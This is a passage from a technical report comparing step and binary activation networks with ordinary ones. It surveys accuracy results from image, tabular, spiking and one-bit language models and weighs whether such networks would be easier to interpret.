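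Adding layers does not reduce this number. Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the expressivity of deep Heaviside networks*, prove that along any straight line through the input space, a step network's output has at most p + 1 constant pieces, where p is the number of units in the first hidden layer. For any continuous target function, it follows that

largest error ≥ (highest value − lowest value) / (2(p + 1))

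By this bound, when values range from 0 to 1, an error of 0.01 requires at least 49 first-layer units, and an error of one in a million requires at least 499,999. For a curve such as x², the number of weights a deep ReLU network needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/error, so reducing the error from 0.01 to one in a million roughly triples it.

Kong and colleagues also show two ways to overcome the limit: skip connections, which let later layers read values from before the previous layer, and a few units with no activation function. Suppose skip connections let every layer read x directly. The first unit switches on if x is at least 1/2. The second subtracts 1/2 from x if the first is on, then switches on if at least 1/4 remains. The third switches on if at least 1/8 remains after the earlier subtractions, and so on. For x = 0.7, six such units produce the pattern 101100, which stands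 for the interval from 0.6875 to 0.7031, and the network can output the midpoint, 0.695. Six units are enough for an error below 0.01, although in a layered network other units may have to copy the earlier digits forward.

As in the earlier examples of numbering levels in binary, this uses fewer units but makes them harder to describe. For instance, the sixth unit is on in 32 separate intervals between 0 and 1.

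Step activations have an advantage when the target function has sudden jumps. Kong and colleagues show that two layers of step units can exactly represent a rule such as "each of d inputs lies within its own range", with 2d units in the first layer and one in the second. A ReLU network can only approximate the jumps at the edges of each range, and needs large weights to do so closely. A step network therefore needs more units, or loses more accuracy, when the target varies smoothly than when it consists of sharp categories.

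### The cost of binary activations alone

Most accuracy figures for binary networks mix the effects of binary activations and binary weights. Baluja separated them by keeping ordinary weights and changing only how many values each hidden unit could output. The continuous networks received the same amount of tuning. One task was to reproduce the smooth surface sin(10x) × cos(5y) with two hidden layers:

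| Hidden units | Error with 10 per layer | Error with 20 per layer | Error with 50 per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| ReLU | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 2 levels | 13.72 | 7.70 | 3.39 |
| 4 levels | 6.69 | 2.04 | 0.78 |
| 32 levels | 1.40 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 256 levels | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

With 50 units per layer, the binary network's error is still about 30 times that of the continuous networks. The number of bits doesn't fully explain the gap, since ten units with 32 levels each hold the same 50 bits as 50 binary units but have less than half the error. There are also fewer units to interpret, though someone would have to explain what their levels mean.

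In a test of whether a point lies on a black or a red square of a checkerboard, a binary network with two hidden layers of ten units was 71.1 percent accurate, while a tanh network of the same size was 97.5 percent accurate. The binary network reached 97.4 percent with 50 units per layer, so on this task it needed about five times the width to match the tanh network.

Park and colleagues made a similar comparison on four tabular datasets, using networks with three hidden layers of 256, 256 and 128 units. The tasks are to predict the quality of wine, the age of abalone (a kind of shellfish), which customers will leave a company, and which borrowers will fail to repay. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

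| Dataset | Measure | Ordinary network | Steps, trained with HTAF | Steps, trained with straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Error (lower is better) | 0.693 | 0.730 | 0.794 |
| Abalone | Error (lower is better) | 2.003 | 2.106 | 2.620 |
| Customers | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.831 | 0.828 | 0.816 |
| Borrowers | AUROC (higher is better) | 0.787 | 0.778 | 0.773 |

The step networks again lose more accuracy when predicting quantities than when answering yes/no questions. The last two columns show that much of the apparent loss comes from the training method. Switching from straight-through training to HTAF removes 83 percent of the gap to the ordinary network on the abalone data and 63 percent on the wine data. Better training methods might shrink the remaining gaps, so these gaps are upper limits on the accuracy lost by using step activations in networks of this size.

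### Binary networks on photographs

ImageNet has long been the main test for larger binary networks. *1 bit is all we need* (2025) reports that in 2016 an early binary version of the image network AlexNet classified 41.8 percent of photographs correctly, and that a design called XNOR-Net raised this to 44.2 percent by rescaling the outputs of binary layers. Later designs added thresholds that adapt during training and connections that carry continuous values past the binary units. Researchers mostly wanted these networks to be small and fast, so they had no reason to keep every hidden value binary.

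Recent designs continue to add levels. *BD-Net* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the best ImageNet result among binary networks that use a similar amount of computation. Its method uses "1.58-bit" operations, named for the number of bits needed to distinguish three values (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58).

Gupta, Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond a Single Sign*, keep the outputs binary but compare each weighted sum with several thresholds. With two thresholds, the outputs mean "at least the lower threshold" and "at least the higher one". The next layer gives each its own weight. In their image networks based on the VGG-16 design, the number of outputs per layer stays fixed, so more thresholds per sum mean fewer different sums. Both weights and activations are binary, and the accuracies on CIFAR-10 are averages over three runs:

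| Thresholds per sum | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 million | 90.60% |
| 2 | 14.4 million | 91.24% |
| 2 | 9.2 million | 90.00% |
| 4 | 4.6 million | 88.94% |
| 1 | 4.6 million | 85.93% |
| 8 | 2.3 million | 85.32% |

At 4.6 million parameters, networks with four thresholds per sum scored 3 points higher than networks with one. This is encouraging for readability, because a graded quantity is easiest to read from binary outputs when each unit shows whether the quantity is at least some value. A reader could interpret one sum and its four thresholds instead of four unrelated sums. However, Gupta and colleagues did not examine what the units mean, so the sums might still be polysemantic.

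The benefit did not carry over to ImageNet. In single runs, a binary vision transformer was 59.95 percent accurate with one threshold and 60.02 percent accurate with two thresholds in its first three layers. Using two thresholds in more layers lowered accuracy slightly. This design passes a continuous copy of each sum to the next operation, so it is not fully binary.

An image network can be made binary with little loss of accuracy on easier photographs. *Hyperbolic Binary Neural Network* (2025) reports 94.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary ResNet18 and 93.0 percent for its best version with binary weights and activations. Because the weights and activations both changed, the 1.8-point drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

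### Language models with one-bit values

News about "1-bit" language models usually concerns their weights. BitNet, the best-known design, combines binary weights with low-precision activations that use more than one bit. Despite its title, *Achieving binary weight and activation for LLMs using Post-Training Quantization* (2025) describes a method that stores each activation in four bits, which allows 16 levels.

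Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *QuEST*, did train language models with one bit for each weight and each activation. They trained Llama-style models of 30 to 800 million parameters at several levels of precision, then estimated how many ordinary parameters each low-precision parameter is worth:

| Bits per weight and activation | Worth of one parameter | Parameters needed to match one ordinary one |
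|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 1 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1 |

By this estimate, a one-bit model with 800 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 16 million.

A further experiment suggests that the activations cause much of this loss. When Panferov and colleagues rounded only the weights, one-bit models were competitive with three-bit models that used the same amount of memory. When they rounded the activations as well, one-bit models were far behind. In these models, the worth of a parameter divided by its number of bits is 0.02 for one bit and 0.14 for three, a sevenfold difference. They did not publish a worth for the weight-only models, so we can't say exactly how much of the factor of 50 comes from activations.

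These models are also a poor test of readability. Before rounding, the method applies a Hadamard transform, which replaces a set of values with sums and differences of all of them. Each resulting bit therefore depends on a mixture of many units rather than on whether one unit is on. The mixing spreads out extreme values, which makes rounding less harmful, but it also undoes any tendency of features to line up with single units. Training still worked without the transform, but the one-bit models were worse.

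Rounding a trained model's activations directly also lowers accuracy. *SpikingMamba* (2025) reports that limiting activations to 0 or 1 in a 130-million-parameter language model lowered average accuracy by up to 9.7 percent. The project then used neurons with three levels and extra paths for large values.

Park and colleagues replaced the activation functions in the last layers of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 3.5 9B with step functions and fine-tuned the models on common-sense questions. Accuracy fell as they replaced more layers, but it fell less with HTAF than with the straight-through estimator. These models have gated units, so if only the activation function becomes a step, a unit can switch off completely but still outputs a continuous value when it is on.

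### Spikes that carry graded values

Spiking language models look like better evidence for binary units, because a spike either happens or doesn't. In *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026) trained such models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The models did about as well as ordinary ones on language understanding and common-sense tasks, but were clearly worse at predicting text.

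Each neuron in these models spikes at most once, but the time of the spike encodes a number. A spike before a reference time represents a positive value, a later spike represents a negative value, and the distance from the reference time gives the value's size. If a chip can distinguish 1,000 moments, a single spike can encode any of 1,000 values. Recording only whether the neuron spiked would lose most of the information, as would recording only whether a ReLU unit was active.

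*Matterhorn* (2026) shows the same thing at a larger scale. It converts Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters into spiking form without loss, but the conversion starts from models with four-bit activations and reproduces their values exactly. The spikes therefore carry up to 16 levels per activation. Settings that reduced the number of spikes further lost information. In the 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the spike rate from 5.19 to 2.33 percent raised perplexity from 5.74 to 13.25.

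Inexact conversions to spiking networks can match the original less closely as models get larger. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) found that the share of output matching the original GPT-2 models fell from 88.3 percent for the smallest converted model to 71.8 percent for the largest. Other spiking models do well partly because some of their units don't spike. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) attributes the relatively good results of one competitor, SpikeLM, partly to its ordinary GELU units.

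### More units or a shorter circuit?

A network that needs many more units may be harder to read even if each one is simpler. Some proposals would build readable language models from sparse ternary weights and on/off units. Critics argue that such a model would need so many more units to match an ordinary one that it would be no easier to understand. Supporters reply that most of the weights would be zero, so one could delete them, turn the remaining units into logic gates and simplify the circuit. The final circuit might then have fewer parts than the original network.

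Guesses about the increase in size have ranged from about 2 times to 10,000 times. Panferov and colleagues estimate 6 times for two bits and 50 times for one bit. A ternary value carries 1.58 bits, which is between the two. By these estimates, a model with 70 billion parameters would grow to between 420 billion and 3.5 trillion parameters, although nobody has checked whether the estimates hold for models so much larger than the ones in the experiment.

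Converting units into logic gates initially makes the network larger. A step unit with ternary weights counts how many inputs push it toward switching on and how many push against, which takes roughly five two-input gates per nonzero weight. If a ternary network starts with six times as many weights as the original, that makes 30 gates per original weight. Sparsity and simplification would have to remove about 97 percent of them to bring the number of gates down to the original number of weights. At 50 times as many weights, they would have to remove 99.6 percent.

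That much sparsity may be possible. OpenAI's sparsest transformers kept only about one weight in 1,000, but their units were smooth, and their circuits were harder to binarize than those of denser models. The evidence on logic simplification is less encouraging, since the circuit mentioned earlier for small photographs still had almost 29 million gates after simplification.

Gate count may also be the wrong measure of how easy a network is to interpret. The majority vote of 21 inputs described earlier can be stated in one sentence, but a circuit for it has about 90 gates, which would make that rule hard to see. A better tool would keep thresholds and counts where they give short descriptions, and use gates elsewhere.

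Critics also expect features in superposition to interfere more when units have fewer levels, which would force the network to use more units. Supporters point out that n on/off units can still represent more than n features. Both can be right, depending on how many features are present at once. Suppose 100 units represent 1,000 features, each feature switches on its own random set of five units, and a feature counts as present when all five are on. If two features are present, about ten units are on, and a third feature falsely appears in about one in 300 such inputs. If ten features are present, about 40 units are on, and almost nine others falsely appear on average.

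Each unit in this example also belongs to the codes of 50 unrelated features on average, so it is polysemantic. Some people welcome the increase in size because a larger network might be easier to interpret if interference forced it to give each feature its own unit. They imagine a very wide network in which only a small part is active at a time and each unit does one thing.

In such a network, the number of active units would matter more for understanding a single prediction than the total. A network with 50 times as many units as a dense original, but only 2 percent of them active on each token, would have the same number of active units per token. Someone would still have to label every unit once, perhaps with a language model's help. No experiment has yet compared how well people understand a step network and an ordinary network of equal accuracy after simplifying both.
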